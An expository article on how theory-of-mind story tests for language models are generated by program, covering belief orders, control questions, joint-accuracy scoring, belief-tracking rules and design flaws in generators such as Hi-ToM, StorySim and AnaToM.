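# Generating Theory-of-Mind Story Tests by Program: Information, Diversity and Quality

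## What a theory-of-mind story test contains

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or intend. Psychologists have studied it in children since the early 1980s, often by acting out a short story and asking a question about a character in it. Researchers now give written stories of the same kind to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed these tests in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* and found that stories remain the most common format and that most of the work concerns belief, although theory of mind also covers desires, emotions and several other mental states.

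Each item in a theory-of-mind story test has a story, a question, sometimes a list of answer options, and a stored correct answer, called the label. A script marks the model's reply by comparing it with the label. Many of the stories are generated by a program.

### The Sally–Anne story

Most of the generators imitate the Sally–Anne test, a story that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

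Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children gave that answer. Children under about four usually point to the box, where the marble really is.

Sally has a false belief, meaning a belief that no longer matches the facts of the story. Had she stayed and watched, she would have a true belief and would look in the box. The false-belief version is more informative because the correct answer differs from the marble's actual location. In the true-belief version, a model can answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without taking Sally into account. But a model could pass a test made only of false-belief stories by always naming the first container, so test builders include both kinds.

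### Beliefs about beliefs

The order of a question is the number of nested beliefs it asks about. "Where will Sally look for the milk?" is first order because the answer depends on what Sally believes, even though the question doesn't mention belief. "Where does Anne think Sally will look for the milk?" is second order. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the third-order example "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk?" Questions of the third order and above are called higher-order questions. HI-TOM (usually written Hi-ToM) is a set of generated stories with questions up to the fourth order.

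A second-order question needs a story in which one character can be wrong about what another character thinks. Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer wrote the classic one in 1985. John and Mary are in the park, where an ice-cream man tells them that he is staying for the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, he meets Mary and tells her too. The correct answer to "Where does John think Mary will go for ice cream?" is the park. Both know where the man is, but John doesn't know that Mary knows. Perner and Wimmer found that children could answer correctly at six or seven, some years after they can answer the first-order question about Sally and her marble.

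Papers count orders differently. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) counts every mental state in the reasoning, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third order. If the "I" is the person answering the question, this count is one higher than a count of the beliefs the question asks about. Before comparing "third-order" results from two papers, it helps to look at an example question from each.

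### Why the test also asks about plain facts

Besides the belief question, psychologists ask where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was at the beginning (the memory question). Both are control questions, which concern the facts of the story, present or past, and need no reasoning about beliefs. A child who answers "basket" to the belief question but cannot say where the marble is now may have been guessing.

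*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) uses stories that show how the questions fit together. Anne and Sally are in the kitchen and the milk is in the fridge. In the true-belief story, Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally is there. In the false-belief story, Sally leaves before Anne moves it. The second-order false-belief story continues the false-belief story. Anne leaves too, and then Sally returns and sees the milk in the pantry, but Anne has no way of knowing that Sally has seen it. The correct answers are as follows.

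| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First order: where will Sally look? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second order: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

A system that always answered "fridge" would get six of these twelve questions right, as would one that always answered "pantry". On the false-belief story, the "fridge" system would appear to understand beliefs because it would get both belief questions right, but it would give the wrong location for the milk.

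Control questions also help narrow down why a model fails. In *AnaToM*, a framework for generating such stories, Suzuki, Ishigaki and Maeda (2025) report that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered more than 99% of the memory and reality questions but under 4% of the second-order false-belief questions. The model could evidently find the objects. Without the control questions, a reader might have blamed the low second-order score on the length of the stories or their stiff prose.

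### From psychology to generated stories

The machine version of the test grew out of bAbI, a set of exercises introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). The exercises come from a simulation, built like an old text adventure game, in which characters go to places, pick things up and put them down. The program turns each action into a sentence and then generates a question such as "Where is John?" It can look up the true answer because it stores the state of the simulated world.

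None of the bAbI exercises dealt with what a character believes. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) added beliefs in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*. They wrote templates, which were fixed sequences of actions with empty slots, and had a program fill the slots with people, objects and containers. In some templates Sally saw the milk move, and in others she was out of the room. They then took a neural network from 2015 that had done well on bAbI and trained it on stories of the same form as the test, half with true beliefs and half with false ones. Its median accuracy was still only about 55% on each kind. The following year, Nematzadeh and colleagues added second-order questions and controls to the format.

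In 2017, the most obvious reason to generate stories by program was the number needed. The networks of the time learned each task from scratch, and Nematzadeh and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples, more than anyone would want to write by hand. Today's language models are already trained, so a tester needs far fewer items. But comparing conditions still takes many stories in each, and the stories can be long. In one experiment in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) gave each model 100 stories of 100 events each.

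A program can also vary one feature of a story while keeping the others fixed. Suzuki and colleagues describe raising the number of characters from two to five while keeping the numbers of objects, containers and places the same. They deliberately used stiff template sentences so that differences in wording would not affect the comparison. Getachew and Saparov's generator, StorySim, controls the number of steps between when a character last sees where somebody went and when the character's belief about that person's location becomes false. A human author could do this for one story, but a program is better suited to doing it for hundreds, with several different gaps, without mistakes about who was in which room.

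A story test also contains labels, which are the correct answers to its questions. The program that moves the milk can record who was in the kitchen and use that record to compute what each character believes, including what each believes about the others. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes every answer from such a record and uses no language model to produce its questions or answers. The alternatives are to pay people to label each item or to ask a language model for the answer. Using a language model is awkward when the purpose of the test is to find out whether language models can answer.

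The newest reason is that a fresh story is unlikely to be in a model's training data. The Sally–Anne story is all over the internet, so a model may have memorized its ending. Getachew and Saparov gave the exact Sally–Anne set-up to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both scored 100%. On randomly generated first-order stories of the same length, five events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Memorization probably explains part of that drop, but perhaps not all of it. StorySim's standard first-order questions are about where one character thinks another person is, and people who wander between rooms may be harder to follow than a toy that moves once. Once a generated set is posted publicly online, it can then end up in training data too, and Getachew and Saparov think this has very likely happened to ToMi, a widely used set from 2019.

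### Two scores called joint accuracy

A test with several questions per story can score each answer separately. As the milk table shows, this gives too much credit to a system that repeats one word. Joint accuracy is stricter because it gives credit only when a set of related answers about one story are all correct. Two definitions of joint accuracy are in use, and they measure different things.

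Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, the paper that introduced ToMi, ask six questions about every story: reality, memory, a first-order question about each of two characters, and a second-order question in each direction. A story counts only if all six answers are right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_J(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\prod_{q\in Q_s}\mathbf{1}(\hat a_q=a_q)$$

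Here $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ is the set of questions about story $s$, $a_q$ is the correct answer to question $q$, and $\hat a_q$ is the model's answer. The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Each story's score is the product of these terms, so one wrong answer makes it zero.

If a model gets each of the six questions right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its joint accuracy is $0.9^6\approx 0.53$. It therefore gets at least one question wrong in almost half of the stories.

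Real errors are seldom independent. With the same 90% on every question, joint accuracy could be as high as 90%, if all the mistakes fall on the same stories, or as low as 40%, if no story has more than one. In Le and colleagues' results, a memory network, the type of model Grant and colleagues used, averaged 77.2% on ToMi's separate questions. If its errors had been independent, its joint score would have been about 19%, the product of its accuracies on the six questions. The actual score was 44.3%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain stories.

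In Hi-ToM the unit of credit is the question. Each story has five, from order zero (the reality question) to order four, and a question counts only if the model has also answered every lower-order question on that story correctly. In the notation above, with $a_{s,j}$ for the correct answer to the question of order $j$ on story $s$, the joint accuracy at order $k$ is

$$J_k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\prod_{j=0}^{k}\mathbf{1}(\hat a_{s,j}=a_{s,j})$$

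He and colleagues reason that a model that cannot say what Sally thinks should not be able to work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks, so a model that answers only the harder question correctly was probably lucky. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that each question here has 15 answer options, so a blind guess succeeds only about 6.7% of the time.

Under this second definition, $J_k$ can never increase as $k$ rises. If the 90% model is equally accurate at every order and its errors are independent, its joint accuracy is 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% at orders zero to four. This decline could be mistaken for difficulty with more deeply nested beliefs, even though fourth-order questions are no harder for the model than first-order ones. To tell whether depth itself is the problem, one also needs the ordinary accuracy at each order.

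### What a generated item has to get right

Neither score is very useful if the items are bad, and a program can generate bad items as fast as good ones. An item has to meet three requirements.

The story must determine the answer, but the answer often depends on conventions that the story leaves unstated. In Grant and colleagues' false-belief story, Sally leaves the kitchen, Anne moves the milk, and Sally comes back. The correct answer is the place where Sally put the milk. Nematzadeh and colleagues treat all containers as transparent, so anyone who walks in sees where the milk is, and Sally would have a true belief when she returned. Networks trained on thousands of examples could learn whichever convention applied, but a language model without that training has to guess unless the prompt states the rule.

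It must also be impossible to find the answer without tracking beliefs. Le and colleagues' minimum condition is that nobody should be able to solve the test without some information about the other agent. Generated stories are especially likely to break this rule, because a program that builds every false-belief story the same way leaves the same patterns in each, which a model can learn.

The stored label must also be correct. People who label stories by hand make scattered mistakes, but a program with one faulty rule about who saw what will mislabel every story the rule affects. It will then mark down models that answer those stories correctly.

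## Writing a program that generates stories and works out the answers

The early generators filled in fixed outlines. Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a small grammar that grouped words by the roles they could play in an action. Sally is an agent, so she can move things, and an apple is an object, so an agent can move it. Hi-ToM, by He and colleagues, adapted those scripts. Its program takes lists of rooms, objects, containers and characters, plus a number of chapters, and fills a chapter template from the lists. It chooses at random whether each character moves the object to another container. Chapters therefore differ in their details but follow much the same outline.

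Several later generators instead simulate a small world, as bAbI did, and also track what each character believes. At each step, the program picks an event that could happen next, updates its records and writes a sentence about the event.

### Choosing a cast and making things happen

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) trains a small language model on stories like these and describes the program that generates them in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The program first draws four people from a list of 40 names, three rooms from 16, four objects from 20, three containers from 12 and four topics of conversation from 12. Only these can appear in the story.

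Eight opening events set the initial state. Each person enters a random room, and somebody puts each object into a container whose room the story names. The reader needs these events as much as the program does, because a question about where somebody last saw the harmonica may have no answer if the story never says where it started.

Twelve random events of seven types follow, in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects, and tell each other things privately or out loud. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step tasks, includes a simpler generator with five types of step, all movements of people or objects. The generator makes a story harder by adding steps.

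Every type of event has preconditions, which say when it can happen, and effects, which say what it changes. In ExploreToM, their 2024 generator, Sclar and colleagues write an action as a function that turns one state of the story into the next:

$$a:\ (ws,\ b_1,\ b_2)\ \mapsto\ (ws',\ b_1',\ b_2')$$

Here $ws$ is the state of the world, $b_1$ holds what each character believes about the world, and $b_2$ holds what each character thinks each other character believes. The worked example is "Beth left the kitchen." The precondition is that Beth is in the kitchen. The action removes her from the kitchen in $ws$. In $b_1$, everyone who was in the kitchen now believes she has left, and everyone else keeps their earlier beliefs. In $b_2$, the people who were in the kitchen think that the others who were there know she has left, and that nobody else does.

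This way of describing actions comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, argue that theory-of-mind tests that look quite different rest on the same few rules of this kind. They wrote a small set of rules with seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell) and applied it to three existing tests. Their system starts from a finished story rather than generating one. A language model translates the story into actions, and a program carries them out in order, ignoring any whose preconditions fail.

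When a generator proposes an impossible event, it draws another one, which changes the mix of events. In Nadgir and colleagues' program, putting an object into a container is the most common proposal, at about 25%. Only 29% of these proposals are possible. The rest usually fail because the object is in a different room from the person who is supposed to move it, so these events make up only about 12% of the random events in the finished stories. Carrying an object to another room makes up 17% of proposals but 25% of events, because the program chooses only from possible moves. A designer who wants plenty of Sally–Anne moves should count the events in the finished stories rather than rely on the probabilities in the code.

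The program then uses a template to turn each event into a sentence. The template for putting something in a container has slots for the person, the object and the container, and names the room the container is in. Without the room, a reader may be unable to tell who could have seen the object. ToMi's stories often leave the room out. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a program to repair these stories by adding a sentence such as "The basket is in the front yard" whenever an object appeared in a container or moved to a new one.

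### The witness rule

The same 2023 paper gives a general rule for updating beliefs of any order. Sclar and colleagues built their tracker, SymbolicToM, to help language models answer questions about existing stories, but the rule works just as well in a generator.

They write $B_{p_1 \dots p_k}$ for what $p_1$ thinks that $p_2$ thinks, and so on down to what $p_k$ thinks about the world. So $B_{\text{Ben}}$ is what Ben believes, and $B_{\text{Ben},\text{Ann}}$ is what Ben thinks Ann believes. For each event $e$, the program works out the set of witnesses $W(e)$. Then

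$$e \text{ changes } B_{p_1 \dots p_k} \ \text{ only if } \ p_i \in W(e) \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

Every character named in the chain has to witness the event. Suppose Ben moves a marble while Ann is out. Ben knows Ann missed it, so he has no reason to change his mind about what she believes. Ann doesn't know anything happened, so she has no reason to change her mind about what he believes.

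The rule needs some conventions before it can run, including one for who counts as a witness. Most generators count everyone in the room, which works for small places such as kitchens. Sclar and colleagues point out that this fails for larger places, since a person in the USA does not witness everything that happens there.

The programs also differ in what a witness learns. In ExploreToM, the people in the kitchen learn that Beth has left but not where she went. In StorySim, they also see where she goes, and Getachew and Saparov state this rule in the model's prompt.

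The designer also has to decide what characters learn when they enter a room. In SymbolicToM, they learn who is there and where the visible objects are. This matches the transparent containers used by Nematzadeh and colleagues. They chose transparent containers because closed ones would require some stories to include a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", and a model could learn to give a particular answer whenever it saw such a sentence. ToMi's containers are opaque, so only characters who were in the room when the object moved know where it went.

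### One story, event by event

Ann, Ben and Cal are in a kitchen with a basket, a box and a drawer. They can all see a marble in the basket. Ann leaves. Ben moves the marble to the box and leaves. Cal moves it to the drawer. Nobody comes back, so it doesn't matter here what people learn when they enter a room.

| Event | Witnesses | Marble | $B_{\text{Ann}}$ | $B_{\text{Ben}}$ | $B_{\text{Cal}}$ | $B_{\text{Ben},\text{Cal}}$ and $B_{\text{Cal},\text{Ben}}$ |
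|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Ben, Cal | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Ann leaves | Ann, Ben, Cal | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Ben moves the marble to the box | Ben, Cal | box | basket | box | box | box |
| Ben leaves | Ben, Cal | box | basket | box | box | box |
| Cal moves the marble to the drawer | Cal | drawer | basket | box | drawer | box |

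The bottom row has the first-order answers. Ann will look in the basket, Ben in the box and Cal in the drawer.

Four of the six second-order questions involve Ann, and the answer to each is the basket because she missed both moves. The other two are where Ben thinks Cal will look and where Cal thinks Ben will look, and the answer to both is the box. Ben is wrong about Cal, who has since moved the marble, but Cal is right about Ben.

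The third-order question "Where does Cal think Ben thinks Cal will look?" names Cal and Ben. Only Cal saw the marble go into the drawer, so that move doesn't affect the answer. Both saw it go into the box, so the answer is the box. There are twelve third-order questions in which no name appears twice in a row. The answer is the basket for the ten that involve Ann and the box for the other two, Cal–Ben–Cal and Ben–Cal–Ben.

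The same calculation works for any order. List the times at which the story showed somebody where the marble was, including the start, and find the latest one that every named character witnessed:

$$t^{*} = \max\{\, t : \{p_1, \dots, p_k\} \subseteq W(e_t) \,\}$$

The answer is the marble's location just after $e_{t^{*}}$. This story is a useful first test of a new belief tracker because its answers are easy to work out by hand and include all three containers.

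The formula also exposes a weakness, because the answer depends only on which characters the question names, not on their order. What Ben thinks Cal believes is therefore always the same as what Cal thinks Ben believes, and a question about Cal–Ben–Cal has the same answer as one about Cal–Ben. In this story, the third-order questions are longer than the second-order ones but take no more information to answer.

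Sclar and colleagues found something similar when they asked several models third-order questions about stories that also had three characters and two moves. GPT-4 answered 26% correctly on its own and 100% with help from a version of SymbolicToM that tracked only two levels of belief. They suggest that tracking two levels was already enough to steer models away from events that the relevant characters had missed.

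A generator can break the symmetry by letting a character watch in secret, as ExploreToM and the program by Nadgir and colleagues do. If Ann peeks through the window while Cal moves the marble to the drawer, she thinks Cal will look in the drawer, but Cal still thinks Ann will look in the basket.

Another problem is that people also draw conclusions from what they find. In the second-order milk story of Nematzadeh and colleagues, Sally comes back to find Anne gone and the milk moved from the fridge to the pantry. If asked where Sally thinks Anne will look for the milk, most people would probably say the pantry, since Anne is the obvious person to have moved it. The witness rule gives the fridge, because the milk was there the last time both of them saw it. The original test avoids this difficulty by asking only where Anne thinks Sally will look. A program that also asked where Sally thinks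 Anne will look would store a label that many readers would dispute.

### What deeper tracking costs

SymbolicToM stores a separate picture of the world for each chain of names. With $n$ characters and a maximum order of $m$, it stores $n^m$ pictures, so three characters at third order need 27 and five characters at fourth order need 625. It extends shorter chains to length $m$ by repeating the last name, so at third order $B_{\text{Ann}}$ becomes $B_{\text{Ann},\text{Ann},\text{Ann}}$.

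Such numbers are small for a computer, although they grow exponentially with the order. Sclar and colleagues suggest reading the questions first and tracking only the chains they mention. If nobody ever watches in secret, the sequence of names in a chain makes no difference, so the program needs only one picture for each group of characters, however deep the questions go. That is seven pictures for three characters and 31 for five.

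The programmer's time may be the more serious problem. Sclar and colleagues wrote and tested the belief updates for each ExploreToM action by hand, and they stopped at second order, as did Nadgir and colleagues. To add a third level by hand, a programmer would have to decide, for every action, what each character thinks each other character thinks everyone else believes. The general witness rule avoids this work, but only for events that all the witnesses know they have witnessed together.

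### Producing the questions

Once the beliefs are in place, Nadgir and colleagues' program can easily generate the questions. For every pair of a person and an object, it generates a question about where that person will search. For every pair of people, it generates a question about where one thinks the other will search. It also generates similar questions about who knows about which topic, and it takes the answers directly from the stored beliefs.

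This produces far more questions than needed, so the program keeps four per story. It gives priority to questions whose answer would change if they named a different character, because a model can answer the others without working out who believes what.

A random story rarely contains the situation a tester wants. Of 14,261 questions the program produced, about 30% were about false beliefs. More than half asked what one person thinks another knows about a topic. Only around 240 were Sally–Anne questions in the strict sense, asking which container a person with a false belief will search. A tester could generate more stories and discard most of them. AnaToM and StorySim instead give the designer more control over what happens in the story.

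### AnaToM: a story as a path through world states

Suzuki and colleagues describe each moment of a story with a short string of letters and slashes, such as AACOOC/ACO/. Slashes separate rooms, A is a character (they say "agent"), C is a container, and the Os after a C are the objects inside it. In this example, the first room has two characters, a container holding two objects, and an empty container. The second has one character and a container holding one object, and the third is empty.

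An agent can either go to another room or move an object between two containers in the room it is in. If an agent in the first room moves an object to the empty container, the string becomes AACOCO/ACO/. A story is a sequence of these strings, with a sentence for each step from one to the next.

The designer sets the numbers of agents, objects, containers and rooms, and the number and order of the actions. The base setting has three agents, three objects, three containers and three rooms. If each had its own name, the program could place them in $3^9 = 19{,}683$ ways, because each agent and container could be in any of three rooms and each object in any of three containers. AnaToM counts placements as the same if they differ only in how the names are assigned, leaving 97 initial placements.

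The program picks a placement and assumes that all the agents know where the objects in their own room are. It then applies a sequence of actions, looking ahead to avoid states where the next action is impossible. In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, each story had two object moves and two room changes. These four actions can come in six orders, and the experiment used the five that can produce a false belief. In the sixth, both moves come first, so nobody can leave before a move and miss it.

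The program generated 1,000 stories in the base setting and 1,000 in each of six others. Each of the six changed only the number of agents, objects or containers, to four or five. Every story has six questions: one about memory, one about reality, and a true-belief and a false-belief question at both first and second order. The mix of questions is therefore the same in every setting, so it cannot be the reason if a model does worse with five agents than with three.

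The starting positions are much less even. In 300 of the 1,000 base stories, two agents begin in one room with all the containers and objects, while the third agent is elsewhere. All three agents begin in separate rooms in only 29 stories. This is probably a side effect of keeping only stories that work, because an agent has to see an object and then miss it being moved, and a move needs two containers in the same room. The number of possible placements, 97, is therefore a poor guide to how varied the finished stories are.

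### StorySim: key events at chosen times

Getachew and Saparov wanted long stories in which a few important events happen exactly when the designer says. In StorySim, the designer writes a storyboard

$$D = (C, \phi, G, E, n)$$

where $C$ is the set of characters, $\phi$ is the action they perform, $G$ is a map of which places connect to which, $E$ is the list of fixed events and $n$ is the length of the story. The program fills the remaining steps with random events that don't conflict with the fixed ones.

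For one set of experiments they used eight characters, six connected places and 100 events. The only action was entering a place. If the question is "Where does Bob think Alice is?", the storyboard looks like this, with $d$ standing for a number that the designer chooses:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| before 10 | random events |
| 10 | Bob and Alice are in the same place |
| 11 | Alice goes to a second place, and Bob sees where she goes |
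| 12 to $12 + d$ | random events that don't affect Bob or Alice |
| $12 + d$ | Alice goes to a third place, and Bob doesn't see |
| after that, up to 100 | random events that don't affect Bob or Alice |

Bob thinks Alice is in the second place. The designer knows this before the program writes the story, because the storyboard guarantees it. Getachew and Saparov call $d$ the mislead distance and vary it to test whether a model does worse when Bob's belief stays true for longer before Alice moves again.

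The second-order version adds Charlie. All three meet, and Bob and Charlie both see where Alice goes next. Charlie and Alice later meet somewhere else without Bob, and then Alice goes off alone. Bob still thinks that Charlie thinks Alice is where she went after the first meeting, as the witness rule predicts.

The setting can change while the storyboard stays the same. Getachew and Saparov also generated stories in which people join conference calls or jump in and out of holes in a field.

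Because the times are fixed, the right answer in this storyboard is always the place Alice enters at step 11. A model that has never seen the format can't exploit this, but one trained on thousands of these stories could learn to copy the place from the sentence for that step. Anyone using StorySim to make training data should vary the step.

AnaToM is better than StorySim for finding out whether an extra character makes a story harder than an extra container does, since its stories are short and their parts are easy to count. StorySim is better for questions about timing and length because it can put 30 irrelevant events between two important ones, which is impossible in a story with four events.

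### Why neither design lets a language model write the plot

Both teams could have asked a language model to invent the events. Suzuki and colleagues decided against it because the stories might be ambiguous, other researchers might not be able to reproduce them, and the model might produce some kinds of story more often than others. The last problem would be especially awkward in AnaToM, because if stories with five characters also tended to have a different sort of plot, nobody could tell whether the number of characters or the plot had made them harder.

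Getachew and Saparov tried giving GPT-4 the constraints from a storyboard and asking it to write the story, but it often failed to follow them. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but a designer would still have to find the stories that broke the constraints. That means extracting the events and running them through a belief tracker, and it is simpler to let a program generate the events in the first place.

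Yi and colleagues tested a related task, reading stories rather than writing them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered questions about household stories with the help of a formal record of the events. It got 88.3% right with their fixed set of rules and 74.9% when it had to write the rules itself. Even with the fixed rules, the model sometimes translated a story incorrectly. In one story it listed a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container, so opening the cabinet broke a precondition and the record stopped there without warning.

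StorySim can have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase a finished story into more natural prose. The program has already fixed the events and the answer, so the paraphrase only has to preserve who was where.

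## Giving the story enough information for deeper questions

Hi-ToM was designed to include questions up to the fourth order, but the existing scripts stopped at the second. Asking longer questions about the old stories would have been easier, but the paper rejects this because those stories "contain insufficient information for raising a higher-order question." It doesn't specify what information is missing, but the answer follows from the witness rule.

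### Why longer questions repeat shorter ones

As the story of Ann, Ben and Cal showed, the answer under that rule depends only on which people the question names, unless somebody watches in secret or the characters talk.

Two characters form only one group of more than one person, so "Where does Anne think Sally thinks Anne thinks the milk is?" has the same answer as the second-order question. The same is true of any longer question about the two of them.

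A question of order $k$ can therefore have a new answer only if it names $k$ different people, so the story needs at least $k$ characters. ToMi's stories average 2.75 characters, but only two in each story matter and any others are distractors, so a third-order question would reduce to a second-order one.

The number of containers is another limit. ToMi moves one object between two containers, so every question about the object has the same two possible answers, and random guessing is right half the time. For the questions at orders zero to four to all have different answers, the object has to pass through five containers.

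Real situations can involve several levels of knowledge about what others know, even with only two sides. The paper by He and colleagues opens with a line from the television series *Friends*: "They don't know that we know they know we know." Each "know" adds something because each side found something out without the other noticing. That can't happen in a story where characters learn things only by being in a room together in full view of each other, so the generator has to let them find things out secretly or talk.

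### Five people who leave one at a time

Hi-ToM lets its characters talk and has a larger cast. In the first chapter, five people enter a room and see an object in a container. Each in turn either moves the object to another container or leaves it alone, and then walks out. The first to leave misses four turns, the second misses three, and the last misses none.

When everyone is outside, the characters may talk, either by making a public claim that everyone hears or by sending a private message that only one person hears. He et al. made the speakers deceptive, partly to imitate social life and partly because the answers in older tests were always the object's original or final location. A lie can name a container the object has never been in.

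A story with lies needs a rule for who believes them. In Hi-ToM, listeners believe a speaker who left the room later than they did, since the speaker may have seen more recent moves, and ignore claims from a speaker who left earlier.

Each story has one to three chapters, and half of the stories include conversation in at least one chapter. The program also adds distractors, such as a sentence about somebody liking a red container. All five questions about a story concern the same object. Each question from the second order on adds another character's name to the front of the previous question, so the fourth-order question names four different people.

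The averages show how much more room there is for different beliefs:

| Average per story | ToMi | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 8.86 | 26.47 |
| Characters | 2.75 | 5 |
| Containers | 2 | 7.39 |

The user umwyf has publicly posted the stories and the scripts that generate them as *Hi-ToM_Dataset*. The username matches the email address of Yufan Wu, a co-author of the paper.

According to the code, only the first chapter has all five characters. Three of them return in the second chapter and four in the third. For each chapter, the program picks one of three rooms at random and then one of the two objects in it. All five questions are about the object from the first chapter, and each later chapter has a one in six chance of involving that object. In 83% of two-chapter stories and 69% of three-chapter stories, nobody touches it after the first chapter, so the extra chapters mostly add information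 that is irrelevant to the questions.

This matters more for the stories with conversation. In the two-chapter version, the characters talk only in the second chapter, and only about that chapter's object. Five times out of six, their lies are irrelevant to the question.

There are 15 answer options because each of the three rooms has five containers, but the story may mention few of them. In a one-chapter story that the paper prints as a sample prompt, only three appear. A model that picked at random from those three would be right a third of the time.

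### The pear story with and without a lie

He et al. print another one-chapter story, short enough to work through by hand. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop, where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and then Benjamin leave without touching it. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella puts it back in the red treasure chest and leaves.

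Aiden then claims publicly that the pear is in the blue drawer. (Emma also tells Isabella something about a radish, which doesn't affect any question about the pear.)

| Where is the pear, according to the question? | Without Aiden's claim | With Aiden's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Really | chest | chest |
| Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin thinks | suitcase | drawer |
| Aiden thinks | crate | crate |
| Isabella thinks | chest | chest |
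| Isabella thinks Emma thinks | suitcase | drawer |
| Isabella thinks Aiden thinks | crate | crate |
| Aiden thinks Isabella thinks | crate | drawer |

Without the claim, the witness rule determines every answer. Aiden and Isabella were both there when the pear went into the crate, and Aiden missed what happened next. So Isabella thinks that Aiden thinks the pear is in the crate, and Aiden thinks that Isabella thinks it is there.

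Aiden's claim changes what Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin think, because all three left before him and therefore trust him. Isabella left after him, so she doesn't trust him. Aiden knows he is lying, so his own belief stays the same.

It also means that the two questions about Aiden and Isabella, which differ only in the order of the names, can have different answers. This could not happen before anyone spoke. Isabella thinks Aiden believes the pear is in the crate, because she saw him put it there and knows that his own lie hasn't changed his mind. Aiden thinks Isabella now believes it is in the drawer, because, according to the paper's main text, speakers believe that all their listeners trust them.

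The generator has to store more once the sequence of characters in a nested belief matters. umwyf's *Hi-ToM_Dataset / oracle.py* gives the belief tracker a separate table for each order of belief, from first to fourth. With five characters, that makes $5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780$ entries for each object, whereas 31 would be enough if nobody talked or spied.

### Would Aiden expect Isabella to believe him?

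Aiden left Isabella alone with the pear, so he knows that she saw where it was after he had gone and that she may have moved it herself. Most readers would expect him to realize that she won't believe the lie.

The instructions to the model support those readers. Each Hi-ToM prompt includes a list of assumptions:

- People witness everything in a room until they leave it.
- They can work out each other's beliefs only if they have shared a room or communicated.
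- Everyone tends to lie, lying doesn't change the liar's own belief, and people tend to trust those who left later than they did. Everyone knows the order in which people left.
- People know that others can't hear private messages and that anyone can hear public claims.

The list omits the assumption that speakers expect everyone to believe them. Under the listed assumptions alone, Aiden knows that Isabella left after him and so won't trust him. He should still think that she thinks the pear is in the crate, so the two questions about Aiden and Isabella have the same answer again.

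The paper's pseudocode doesn't show which version the labels follow, because it gets the answers from a function that looks them up in a dictionary of beliefs. The released scripts give each public claim one list of people who hear it and another of people who believe it. That fits the version in the main text, since the program could change what the speaker thinks about all the hearers while changing only the believers' own beliefs. If the labels follow that version, a model that reasons correctly from the prompt will lose marks on questions like the one about Aiden and Isabella.

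A similar problem arises with where Emma thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. If she believes his claim, she presumably assumes that he believes it too, so the answer is the drawer. But the list explicitly includes the rule that a claim doesn't change the speaker's belief. A program that applied this rule literally might leave Emma's belief about Aiden's belief unchanged and store the suitcase.

Even the basic trust rule is a little odd, because the prompt says that everyone tends to lie and then has Emma believe Aiden. Her belief makes some sense, since Aiden was in the room longer and she has no better information. He et al. checked the generated items themselves but didn't report giving the test to other people, so it is hard to say how many readers would accept the rule.

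A tester who wants to keep the lying characters can add the missing assumption to the prompt, or ask only questions that have the same answer in both versions, such as where Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is.

A more formal option is dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what people know, including what they know about each other. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a simulator based on this logic to generate data automatically in *DEL-ToM*. The designer still has to choose the assumptions, but must write them down for each kind of event before the program can compute an answer.

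### The earliest leaver gives the answer away

The stories without conversation avoid the trust problem but have a different weakness. Everyone starts in the same room and nobody comes back before the chapter ends, so any group of people sees everything together until the first of them leaves. The answer to a question about that group is therefore whatever that person knew when they left.

In the pear story without the claim, suppose the question is "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is?" Charlotte left first of the four and last saw the pear in the suitcase, so the answer is the suitcase. A reader doesn't need to work out what Aiden thinks about Charlotte or what Isabella thinks about Aiden, so the fourth-order question reduces to the first-order question "Where does Charlotte think the pear is?"

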